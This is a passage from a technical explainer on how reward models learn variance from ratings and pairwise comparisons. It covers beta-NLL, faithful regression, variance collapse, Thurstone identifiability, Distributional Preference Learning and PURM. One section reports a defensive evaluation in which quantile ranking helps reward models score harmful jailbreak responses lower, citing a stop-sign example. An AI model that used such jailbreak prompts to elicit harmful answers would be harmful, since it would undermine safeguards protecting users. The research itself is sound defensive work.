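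*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) calls this "optimization laziness". It makes sense to give very noisy ratings less weight, because they carry little information about the true mean. But early in training, a large error looks the same whether the rating is noisy or the response is just hard to learn.

### Ten million updates on a sine curve

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how bad this can get on a very easy problem. They trained a small network to fit a sine curve of height 0.4, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates with squared error, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million. They also tried other optimisers, but no setting brought the root mean squared error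 (RMSE, the typical size of an error) below 0.1, although 0.01 was achievable.

The network first fit roughly the best straight line through the data and raised its predicted variance to account for the errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so training did little to bend it. Where the network did start to follow the curve, its predicted variance shrank and those points gained weight in the loss, which improved the fit there further.

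Seitzer and colleagues describe the effect as undersampling. The likelihood's gradient with respect to the mean equals that of squared error on an altered dataset, in which each point is sampled with probability proportional to 1/v. In the badly fitted part of the sine curve, that probability fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, so the network was in effect trained on those points a hundredth as often as it should have been.

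The same pattern appeared in simulated robotics. A likelihood-trained model that predicted how an object slides practically ignored a fraction of the data and reported high uncertainty there. The ignored examples were the most important ones because they captured the physical interactions. A reward model could similarly neglect rare, difficult prompts, where a developer most needs to know whether the score is right.

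I would expect the problem to be milder for most human ratings, because it depends on how widely the weights differ.

 

A flat line through the sine curve leaves a mean squared error of 0.08, while the noise has a variance of only 0.0001, so the weights, 1/v, can differ by a factor of 800. The gap is usually smaller with ratings. If one response is scored accurately and its ratings have a variance of 0.2, while another's score is off by 1 and its ratings have a variance of 0.8, the reported variances would be 0.2 and 1.8, and the weights would differ by a factor of 9. But when every annotator agrees on a response, its variance can fall towards zero and its weight can grow without limit. A minimum of 0.05 for v would cap the weight at 20.

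### Beta-NLL

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose is called beta-NLL (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood). It multiplies the loss for each rating by v^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The software treats this factor as a constant when it computes the slopes, so the factor changes the size of each slope but not its direction. The slope with respect to the score becomes

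(m − y) · v^β / v = (m − y) / v^(1−β)

At β = 0.5, this is the error divided by the reported standard deviation. For the two unanimous responses, that gives 1/1 and 0.1/0.1, so the pulls are equal:

| Loss | Error 1, variance 1 | Error 0.1, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood (β = 0) | 1 | 10 |
| Beta-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta-NLL, β = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Squared error | 1 | 0.1 |

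Multiplying a slope by a positive number doesn't change where it is zero. Training can therefore still converge to the true mean and variance, and *Halo* (2026), a forecasting method that uses beta-NLL, treats the two losses as having the same minimum. They share a minimum only if the network can represent the true mean and variance for every response. Otherwise, training leads to a compromise that depends on β.

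Suppose two responses have mean ratings of 2 and 4, each with a variance of 0.1, but the network can't distinguish them well enough to give them different scores. The Gaussian likelihood is highest when the shared score is about 2.05 or, by symmetry, 3.95. At 2.05, the model reports a nearly correct variance of 0.10 for the first response and 3.9 for the second, and training effectively ignores the second. With β = 0.5, training settles at a score of 3 and a variance of 1.1 for both. Both variances are too high, but training ignores neither response.

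The value of the loss also no longer measures quality reliably. For the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, with a correct score of 3 and β = 0.5, the loss is 0.35 at the true variance of 0.8 but only 0.32 at a variance of 0.56. Training still moves towards 0.8, because the slopes are calculated as if the factor v^β were constant. But a developer who saves the model version with the lowest beta-NLL could save the wrong one. Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary likelihood and the error of the mean instead.

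Their benchmarks show that beta-NLL usually improves the mean, though not always. The table gives the RMSE on test data:

| Prediction task | Likelihood | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 6.08 | 5.61 | 5.55 | 4.96 |
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Naval | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00102 | 0.00103 |

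At β = 0.5 the error halves on the energy data but nearly doubles on the yacht data, which has only 308 examples. The first four tasks come from a standard collection of 12 datasets. Squared error was best or statistically tied for best on all 12 of them, β = 0.5 on seven, and the likelihood on five.

The evidence about the variance is weaker. On the log-likelihood of test data, which depends on both the mean and the variance, β = 0.5 was among the best on five of the 12 datasets and the plain likelihood on three. A model that used a Student's t-distribution, which allows for more outliers than the normal distribution, was among the best on ten. In estimating depth from photographs, β = 0.5 slightly reduced the error of the mean (from 0.385 to 0.379) but worsened the log-likelihood (from −4.52 to −7.50).

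Seitzer and colleagues also tried to avoid the weighting altogether by training the standard deviation σ with squared error, using (|y − m| − σ)² as its loss. The resulting variances were too small because this loss is lowest when σ equals the average absolute error, which is never larger than the standard deviation. For the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the average absolute error is 0.8, so the reported variance would be 0.8² = 0.64 instead of the actual 0.8.

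### Faithful regression

Even at β = 1, where the slope for the score matches that of squared error, the variance can still affect the score. Both outputs usually read from the same shared layers, and the variance head's slopes change those layers too. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, cut this connection. They make two changes to ordinary likelihood training:

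1. They multiply the slope for the mean by the reported variance. This cancels the division by v and leaves m − y, as in squared error.
2. They stop the variance's slopes from reaching the shared layers. The variance head can read the shared representation but cannot change it.

They call a model faithful if its expected squared error is no worse than that of the same network trained without the variance head from the same starting weights. Making both changes guarantees faithfulness because the shared layers and the score head receive exactly the same updates as they would without a variance head, so the two networks produce identical scores at every training step.

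Stirn and colleagues tested the faithful method on 11 standard datasets, with labels scaled to a standard deviation of 1. On the naval data, the RMSE was 0.533 with the Gaussian likelihood, 0.159 with beta-NLL at β = 0.5, and 0.025 with both the faithful method and the network without a variance head. The faithful method was best or tied for best at predicting the mean on all 11 datasets, while beta-NLL at β = 0.5 was best or tied on seven.

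The faithful method had the best or tied-best calibration (how well the predicted spread matched the observed errors) on eight datasets, and β = 0.5 did on two. But the comparison excluded any model whose mean was significantly worse than that of the network without a variance head. On the concrete data, this ruled out the plain likelihood, even though its calibration error was much lower than the faithful method's (0.006 against 0.028). The exclusion is reasonable if accurate scores matter most. A model with a poor mean can still be well calibrated if its variance correctly describes its errors, but that variance would overstate how much annotators disagree.

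The guarantee also means that the faithful method's mean can never be better than that of the network without a variance head, even though down-weighting noisy labels sometimes improves the mean. When Stirn and colleagues predicted how well gene-silencing molecules work, β = 0.5 had a lower RMSE than the faithful method on one dataset (0.272 against 0.279).

A second limitation is that training on the mean alone doesn't train the shared layers to keep features that predict only disagreement. Suppose a political joke and a harmless pun have the same average rating, but people disagree much more about the joke. If the shared layers don't keep the features that distinguish them, the variance head can't predict this difference. A reward model built on a pretrained language model may have less of this problem, because its representation already contains much information that isn't needed to predict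 the score.

### When the variance falls to zero

The opposite failure occurs when the mean fits the training ratings too well. Suppose a response has a single rating of 4, but a large pool of annotators would give it an average of 3 with a variance of 0.8. A flexible network can memorise the 4. The squared error is then zero, so training keeps pushing the predicted variance v down, just as it does for unanimous ratings. The slope of the loss with respect to v is 1/(2v), so the push grows stronger as v shrinks.

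Reporting too small a variance raises the loss on new responses. If the model reports a variance of 0.01 and a new rating is one point away from the model's score, the loss is 47.7. With an honest variance of 0.8, the loss would be 0.51.

Having several ratings for each response limits how far the learned variance can shrink, as long as the dataset stores each rating and not just the average. No single score can match ratings of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, so the variance cannot fall to zero. If a network perfectly memorises the average of k independent ratings, the variance it learns averages (k − 1)/k of the true variance. That is zero for one rating, half for two and 80% for five.

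#### Regularisation and priors

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes memorising harder. In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023), Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues trained many pairs of networks, one for the mean and one for the variance, with different penalties on each. When the penalty on the mean network was too weak, the predicted mean passed through every label and the predicted variance vanished. When the penalty was too strong, the predicted mean became flat and the predicted variance accounted for all the differences between labels. The change between these extremes was often abrupt.

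*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss has no finite minimum when a fully flexible model is trained without any penalty. Penalising only the mean or only the variance does not solve the problem. Even a heavily penalised mean can match one label exactly by chance, and an unpenalised variance can then fall to zero at that point.

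Tuning two penalties requires a large grid of training runs. The 2023 study searches only a single line of settings, along which the overall penalty and the mean's share of it increase together. On the concrete data, the chosen model had a mean squared error of 0.11, against 15.0 for beta-NLL. The standard deviation across beta-NLL's six runs was 28.75, so a few failed runs probably account for most of that gap. Beta-NLL did slightly better on the power-plant data (0.03 against 0.04). Even the shorter search requires training many models, which takes a lot of compute for a reward model with billions of parameters.

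Another approach is to use a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Wong-Toi and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Immer and colleagues that puts priors on the network's weights and uses the training data to set their strength. This regularises the network automatically and separates label noise from uncertainty about the weights. Stirn and Knowles earlier put a prior on the variance itself, which discourages very small and very large values.

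#### Separate training and held-out data

Training the mean and the variance separately is as old as the method. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trace it to Nix and Weigend, who in 1994 fitted the variance on data that the mean had not seen, then trained both together in a final phase. In 2019, Skafte and colleagues first trained the mean alone, then alternated between the mean and the variance.

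Jordahn and colleagues compared several of these methods on 13 prediction tasks, covering molecules, people's ages in photographs, house prices and song release years. The collapse was severe on most of them. The table gives the average likelihood loss on the age task before and after they multiplied all the variances by a single constant, which they fitted on held-out photographs:

| Training method | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
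|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| Beta-NLL | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| Faithful | 104 | 3.60 |

Beta-NLL and faithful training protect the mean but do not prevent the variance from collapsing. A single constant fixed most of this because the models' uncertainties were often still in the right order. But no constant can fix the results on four of the molecular properties, because every jointly trained model reported almost the same variance for every molecule.

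Their own method trains the mean with squared error, freezes the network, and fits small linear variance heads on held-out data with the Gaussian likelihood. It reached 3.25 on the age task. The heads read the intermediate layers as well as the last one, because information about the variance was often harder to extract from the last layer. In one large attention-based model of molecules, all layers worked about equally well, which is interesting because language models also rely on attention. On one molecular task, 200 held-out examples were enough for the method to beat the jointly trained models.

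Jordahn and colleagues also ranked nine methods by the quality of their prediction intervals, which should be narrow but still contain the true label. A version of their own method had the best average rank, at 2.0, followed by beta-NLL at 3.2. The plain likelihood averaged 6.0, and faithful training came last at 7.9, behind a model that gave every input the same variance. On the molecular tasks, the faithful models made larger errors on the examples where they were more confident. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the faithful models' shared layers had lost the information needed to predict the variance.

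They did not see the neglect of hard examples that Seitzer and colleagues described. On the age task, every method had an average error between 4.86 and 4.90 years. They suggest that earlier researchers may have stopped training when the likelihood on validation data stopped improving, before the mean had converged. Early stopping cannot explain the sine curve, where 10 million updates were not enough for the mean to converge. So the neglect does occur, but it seems to depend heavily on the network and the data, while variance collapse appeared on most of their tasks.

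#### What a held-out variance measures

A variance fitted on held-out data includes the predicted mean's errors on new responses. Like any variance learned around a wrong mean, it can be used to flag unreliable scores, but it overstates how much the labels disagree.

Stirn and colleagues suggest a way to separate the label variance from the squared error of the predicted mean. They train one model on noisy labels and another on clean or averaged labels, then subtract the second model's variance from the first's. With five ratings per response, the first variance would be the label variance plus the squared error of the mean. The second would be a fifth of the label variance plus roughly the same squared error. The difference is about four fifths of the label variance, so multiplying it by 1.25 recovers the label variance. A developer with several ratings for each held-out response can avoid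 the subtraction by training a head directly on the spread of those ratings, as the previous section described for pairs.

### Evidence from language-model reward heads

No one appears to have published a test of these remedies on a language-model reward head trained on ratings. The tests from 2025 and 2026 come from other fields. For example, *CAAL* (2026) uses beta-NLL and faithful training as baselines for atmospheric data, and *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) uses beta-NLL with β = 0.5 to forecast time series. Recent reward models that report a variance, such as the *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) and Fang and colleagues' model, learn from comparisons rather than ratings, which raises different problems.

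The closest evidence is the likelihood-trained version of URM, which scored 0.3 and 0.7 points below the single-number head on RewardBench. Neglected responses could cause such a gap, but Lou and colleagues report uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.4 points for the likelihood version, so the gap could also be mostly chance. They trained for only one pass through the data, which gives a network little opportunity to memorise ratings, but one of the two starting models had already trained on the same dataset. Repeating the experiment with β = 0.5 and with a frozen mean, and comparing the reported variances with the spread of several ratings per response, would answer much of the question.

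### Choices for someone training on ratings

A sensible first step is to train a reward model with squared error and no variance head, as a baseline for faithfulness. If adding a variance head makes the model's scores less accurate on held-out ratings, the variance is interfering with the mean.

The safest default for estimating the variance seems to be to freeze this model and fit a small head on held-out ratings with the Gaussian likelihood. This leaves the scores unchanged, takes little compute, and avoids training the head on ratings that the mean has memorised. All responses to a given prompt should go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the held-out responses may be too similar to those the model was trained on. The head should take input from some intermediate layers as well as the last one. A separate variance network would also leave the scores unchanged, but it would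 roughly double the compute needed to run the reward model.

Joint training makes more sense when the shared layers need to learn what people disagree about. Beta-NLL with β = 0.5 and a minimum value for the variance is a reasonable starting point. Training only the mean during a warm-up period also helps, because the variance then starts from smaller errors. Wong-Toi and colleagues did this for the first half of training.

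Early stopping should depend on the error of the predicted mean on validation data. The validation likelihood can get worse because the variance is collapsing, even while the mean is still improving, so stopping when the likelihood worsens may leave the mean undertrained. After training, the developer can use held-out ratings to rescale the variances.

Each failure has a recognisable symptom:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
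|---|---|---|
| Scores are worse than those of the model without a variance head, and variance is high where annotators agree | The likelihood neglects badly fitted responses | Beta-NLL, a longer warm-up or a frozen mean |
| Variance is near zero on training data, and the likelihood loss is very high on held-out data | The mean has memorised the ratings | Separate ratings for each response, held-out fitting or rescaling |
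| Scores are accurate, but variance is nearly the same for every response | The head cannot find the relevant features, or the penalty on it is too strong | Intermediate layers, a weaker penalty or joint training |
| Scores are nearly the same for every response, and variance is high | The penalty on the mean is too strong | A weaker penalty on the mean |
| Beta-NLL falls while the ordinary likelihood loss rises | The changing factor v^β distorts the loss value | Choosing the model by validation error and ordinary likelihood |

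## Training on comparisons: what preferences cannot say about variance

A variance head can also train on comparisons, but a comparison provides much less information than a rating because it shows only which of two rewards is higher, not by how much. Two reward models can therefore fit every comparison equally well and still predict very different variances.

### The Thurstone model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the classic model for this setting in 1927. Whenever someone judges response A, its appeal to that person is a draw from a normal distribution with mean m_A and variance v_A. The appeal of B is an independent draw with mean m_B and variance v_B, and the person picks the response with the larger draw. The difference between the draws is also normal, with mean m_A − m_B and variance v_A + v_B, so

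P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(x) is the chance that a normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. The loss is the logarithmic score of the predicted chance of winning, so it is strictly proper for that chance.

Votes on a pair of responses don't determine their variances. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and the pair's combined spread, √(v_A + v_B), is 1, A wins 84% of the time. A wins just as often if the gap and the combined spread are both 10, so even a million votes on the pair could not distinguish the two cases. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by giving every response the same noise. An 84% win rate then always means a gap of 1.67, but the model has no variance to report.

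### Shift and scale

Fang and colleagues prove that two changes to the Thurstone model leave all preference probabilities the same: adding the same constant to every mean, and multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. The first doesn't affect the variances a variance head reports, but the second changes all of them.

The freedom is larger than these two constants suggest, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Nobody votes on whether a recipe for refried beans beats an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Each probability involves a single prompt x, so the shift b and the factor c can differ from prompt to prompt:

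m(x, y) → c(x) · m(x, y) + b(x)

s(x, y) → c(x) · s(x, y)

where y is the response and s its standard deviation. In the formula for the preference probability, b(x) cancels in the gap and c(x) cancels between the gap and the combined spread. Suppose that opinions about political jokes vary three times as much as opinions about recipes, and that the gaps between the jokes' means are also three times as large. A model that reports the same gaps and spreads for jokes and recipes will fit the votes perfectly, although it hides a threefold difference in disagreement.

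The table lists what happens when we multiply all the means and standard deviations on one prompt by 10, which no vote can detect:

| Quantity | Effect |
|---|---|
| Probability that A beats B | None |
| Gap between the means of A and B | 10 times larger |
| Variance of A | 100 times larger |
| Ratio of A's standard deviation to B's | None |
| Ratio of A's standard deviation to that of a response to another prompt | 10 times larger |
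| Which of A and B has the higher 10% quantile | None |

A developer can therefore hope to learn from comparisons which of two answers to the same question is more divisive, but not whether one question is more divisive than another.

Only the shared network connects the prompts. The output layers apply the same weights to every response, and inflating the scale on one prompt alone does not lower the loss. Prompts that the network represents in similar ways will probably end up with similar scales, but this similarity comes from the architecture and the starting weights, not from the annotators. A developer can test for this by training the model several times from different starting weights and comparing the ratios of spreads across prompts. If the ratios differ a lot between runs, the data did not determine them. Similar ratios are weaker evidence that the data did, since all the runs share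 an architecture.

### How many responses per prompt would be enough

For n responses to one prompt, the model has n means and n variances. Since the shift and the scale are free, we can set one mean to 0 and one variance to 1, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. The votes can reveal one probability for each pair of responses:

| Responses to one prompt | Unknowns | Observable probabilities |
|---|---|---|
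| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

Three responses are not enough, even with unlimited votes. Suppose that A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time, and A beats C 92% of the time. Both of these descriptions produce exactly those numbers:

| | Mean of A, B, C | Standard deviation of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal disagreement about all three | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |
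| No disagreement about A | 0.71, 0, −1.18 | 0, 1, 1.33 |

By symmetry, a third description has no disagreement about C and the most about A. An honest report would be quite different for each description.

With four responses, there are as many probabilities as unknowns. With five, there are two more probabilities than unknowns, so a developer could also check whether the Thurstone model fits. Even with enough probabilities, the solution may not be unique. If all the responses have the same mean, every probability is 0.5 whatever the variances are.

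Few datasets come close to meeting these conditions. MultiPref, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed, has two responses and four annotators per comparison. Four votes on a pair with a true probability of 0.76 give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.21, and reducing the error to 0.04 would take roughly 100 votes. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked up to nine responses to one prompt, which gives plenty of pairs, but estimating the probabilities would also require many people to rank the same nine.

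### Correlated and lopsided tastes

The count also assumes that the appeal of A is independent of the appeal of B, which is often false of real tastes. Suppose half of the readers rate a long answer 4 and a short one 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each answer's rating has a variance of 1, so the Thurstone model gives the difference a variance of 2. The actual difference is always 2 or −2, so its variance is 4.

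Comparisons can also miss variation in ratings that is correlated across responses. An annotator who rates everything one point higher than other people do adds to the variance of the ratings but never changes the winner of a comparison. So variance learned from comparisons can differ from variance learned from ratings, even with unlimited data.

If we allow arbitrary correlations, the variance of the difference becomes a separate unknown for each pair. Five responses then give 13 unknowns but only 10 probabilities, and the gap grows with more responses.

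Without the assumption of a normal distribution, comparisons may not determine even the means. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this with a small example. Response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, so its mean is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its mean is −1. B wins half of the votes against A in both populations, so no method that uses only the winners can determine whether B is better or worse than A on average.

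They also show that when every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. In one of their examples, response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest mean value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and it wins 60% of the votes against each rival. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises its average win rate to 65%, above A's 60%. Disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent therefore leads it to score B above A.

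### What a hard label does to the variance

The problems so far concern the minimum of the loss. The path to the minimum has its own difficulty, which we can see in the slope for one comparison. Let g be the winner's mean minus the loser's, S the sum of the two variances, and q = g/√S. The loss is −log Φ(q), and its slope with respect to S is

g · φ(q) / (2 · S^(3/2) · Φ(q))

where φ is the normal density. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, derive the same slope for a reward model that scores images. Every factor except g is positive, so the sign depends only on whether the model ranked the pair correctly:

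| Model's ranking of the pair | Slope at S = 1 | Effect of a training step on the variances |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a gap of 1 | 0.14 | They shrink |
| Tie | 0 | None |
| Wrong, with a gap of 1 | −0.76 | They grow |

The loss depends on the two responses' variances only through their sum, so its gradient is the same for both variances. If one response is divisive and the other is bland, a single comparison cannot show which one is divisive.

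The push on a wrongly ranked pair is about five times as strong as the push on a correctly ranked one, which makes the loss proper. If the response the model ranks higher wins 84 of 100 similar pairs, the total pushes are 84 × 0.144 and 16 × 0.763, both about 12, so the variance doesn't change. If it wins only 60 of the 100, the pushes balance when the predicted probability has fallen to 0.6. This could happen through a rise in the combined spread to 3.95 with the gap still at 1, or a fall in the gap to 0.25 with the spread still at 1.

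So the head helps make the preference probability right on average over similar pairs. But the 40 losses can have several causes. Annotators may have been divided over all 100 pairs, or they may have been unanimous about every pair and the model misranked 40 of them because it missed some feature that the annotators saw. The votes raise the variance in the same way in both cases, so the head tracks the model's training errors and need not track disagreement.

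The variance head can also miss real disagreement. If the dataset stores only the majority choice and the network learns to predict it, every training step shrinks the variance, even on pairs where annotators split three to two. The same happens when a network trains long enough to memorise individual votes. If the model gives two responses equal scores, the variance gets no training signal, although a developer would want the head to flag a pair that divides annotators but appeals to them equally on average.

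Soft labels partly solve this problem. With a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.6, even if the network has memorised the pair, so correct rankings no longer drive the variance towards zero. But the label still determines only the ratio of the gap between the two rewards to their combined spread.

### Distributional Preference Learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues were early to train language-model reward models this way. They wanted to detect "hidden context", meaning anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. Their method, Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), comes in two variants:

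- The mean-and-variance variant adds a variance head and trains it with the Thurstone loss.
- The categorical variant gives each response ten probabilities, one for each of ten evenly spaced reward values between 0 and 1. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a draw from A's distribution exceeds a draw from B's, with ties counting half.

The categorical variant can represent responses that people either love or hate, but its fixed range does not solve the problem of scale, because its loss uses only the order of the ten values. Replacing them with any other increasing numbers, such as 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on, would change the variances but leave every preference probability the same. The reported variances therefore depend on the assumption that the values are evenly spaced. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spread-out distributions to stabilise training,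 and this rewards spread for its own sake.

They first tested DPL on artificial data. Each alternative was a number a between 0 and 1. The reward was a for numbers below 0.8, and either 2a or 0 for numbers above it, depending on a hidden coin toss. At a = 0.9, for example, the true mean is 0.9 and the true variance is 0.81. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model learned scores that followed the Borda count rather than the true means. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to alternatives above 0.8. But this is about the most favourable case for identification, because every alternative is compared with every other, as if one prompt had an unlimited number of responses.

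#### Explained variance on mixed data

The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Mixing the two parts should create disagreement that the reward model cannot explain. At first it did not, because the harmlessness part consisted mostly of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. (When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them on 63% of pairs.)

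They measured the effect with explained variance, the share of the total variation in reward that comes from differences between responses' means:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average reported variance)

| Training data | Mean and variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both variants had the lowest explained variance (r²) on the mixed data, as they should. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would not change r², so r² avoids the simplest form of the scale problem. But it does change if we add a constant to all the means on one prompt, and preferences don't determine that constant. Take two prompts, each with two responses whose means are 0 and 1 and whose variances are 1. The variance of the four means is 0.25, and r² is 0.2. If we add 4 to both means on one prompt,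 no preference probability changes, but r² rises to 0.81.

The fall from 0.89 to 0.53 is still decent evidence that the head detected the conflict, since the models shared an architecture and starting point. But it doesn't show that 47% of the variation in people's rewards was disagreement. The single-criterion models also went through their data twice and the mixed model only once, to equalise the number of training steps. A second pass can further shrink the variance on pairs the head already ranks correctly, which may explain some of the difference.

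#### Ranking by a low quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the distributions to catch jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They ranked responses either by the mean or by the 0.01 quantile, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. All the models in the table trained on the mixed data:

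| Reward model and ranking | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In one example, the prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal, presumably because it was more helpful, but it also had a higher variance, so the refusal ranked first on the low quantile.

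This is a sensible use of a variance learned from comparisons. Both responses answer the same prompt, so neither a shift nor a change of scale can alter which one has the higher quantile. The mean-and-variance model failed on 38 of 187 pairs, a modest improvement on Bradley-Terry's 47, and the categorical model failed on 25. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on harmlessness failed on just 3.7% of the pairs, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

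Zhang and colleagues provide evidence from natural disagreement. They trained distributional reward models on every annotator's label and tested whether the models could separate pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen disagreed pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. The distributional models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models, a large improvement given that guessing scores 0.5. Both datasets record how strongly each annotator preferred the winner, so this result may not carry over to data that records only which response won.

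### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model

The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, or PURM, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and adds normal distributions to it. The model reports a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and the preference probability is the average of the logistic function over all the gaps that the two distributions could produce:

P(A beats B) = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean m_A − m_B and variance v_A + v_B

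This average has no simple formula, so training estimates it by drawing random values of z.

The logistic function has a fixed width, and this breaks the exact scaling invariance. Doubling every mean and standard deviation now changes the probabilities. A close approximation shows how little this helps:

P(A beats B) ≈ σ((m_A − m_B) / √(1 + π(v_A + v_B)/8))

With a gap of 1 and no spread, the probability is σ(1) = 0.731. With a gap of 2 and a combined spread of 2.76, the square root is almost exactly 2, so the approximation again gives 0.731. The exact average is 0.730. Across a whole dataset, we can start from a model with no variance, double every gap, and raise every variance to 3.8, and all the preference probabilities will stay nearly the same. An enormous dataset could in principle detect the remaining differences, but in practice a report of complete agreement fits the votes about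 as well as a report of wide disagreement.

Training also pushes the spread in the same direction as in the Thurstone model. The logistic function bends downwards for positive gaps, so spreading z out lowers the average probability. At a gap of 2, a combined spread of 2.76 reduces it from 0.88 to 0.73, while at a gap of −2 the same spread raises it from 0.12 to 0.27. Training therefore shrinks the spread on correctly ranked pairs and increases it on wrongly ranked ones. PURM's developers regard this as a strength, because the model becomes more confident when it is right. This is useful for predicting the model's own errors, but it does not make the spread an honest report of disagreement.

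#### Why an overlap replaced the spread

PURM's developers found that a large standard deviation did not reliably indicate a doubtful reward, because its meaning depends on how far apart the means are. They replaced it with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. For two normal distributions it is

√(2 s_A s_B / (s_A² + s_B²)) · exp(−(m_A − m_B)² / (4(s_A² + s_B²)))

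The overlap between two distributions equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with many other responses. During reinforcement learning, a policy whose rewards were penalised using this average improved for longer and reached a higher win rate than one penalised using the standard deviation.

One explanation is that the overlap stays the same when we add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same number, so it avoids much of the arbitrariness in the raw spread. But the overlap is averaged over responses to other prompts too. If we added 10 to all the means on one prompt, its responses would barely overlap with those to other prompts and would look almost certain, even though no preference probability had changed. For the same reason, a response with an unusually extreme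 score gets a low uncertainty, which is worrying in a tool meant to catch inflated rewards.

#### The tests with flipped labels and unfamiliar data

The developers trained PURM on data in which they had reversed the winner in a varying share of the pairs. The reported uncertainty rose as this share approached one half and fell again beyond it. This is correct because a dataset with every label reversed is still consistent. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models and a model with several reward heads did not show this pattern. This is not a serious fault in the ensemble, since differences between its models measure ignorance rather than disagreement in the labels.

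They also compared the uncertainty reported on ordinary chat with that on five kinds of unfamiliar data: two sets of mathematics problems, legal questions, and texts in Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was lower on chat than on the other five, while the two alternatives gave similar values on all six.

Both tests measured the overlap, which depends on the means as well as the standard deviations. When half the labels are wrong, even an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns small gaps between mean scores. With standard deviations fixed at 1, shrinking a gap from 2 to 0.4 raises the overlap from 0.61 to 0.98. A model with no variance head could therefore produce the same rise and fall. The test on unfamiliar data may have a similar problem, because a model that cannot tell such responses apart may give them similar scores. Repeating both tests with the standard deviations held constant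 would show what the variance head contributes.

PURM's preference probabilities seem slightly better than those of a standard Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, its accuracy was 84.2% against 82.9%, and its average logarithmic loss was 0.468 against 0.492. Both metrics measure predictions of the winning response, which the votes can identify.

### Penalising variance in an image reward model

Diffusion models create an image or video by removing noise in many small steps. The SURE-LRM reward model of Li and colleagues scores the unfinished, noisy versions and reports a variance for each. Part of the variance is a fixed function of the amount of noise, and a variance head learns the rest by training on comparisons using the Thurstone loss.

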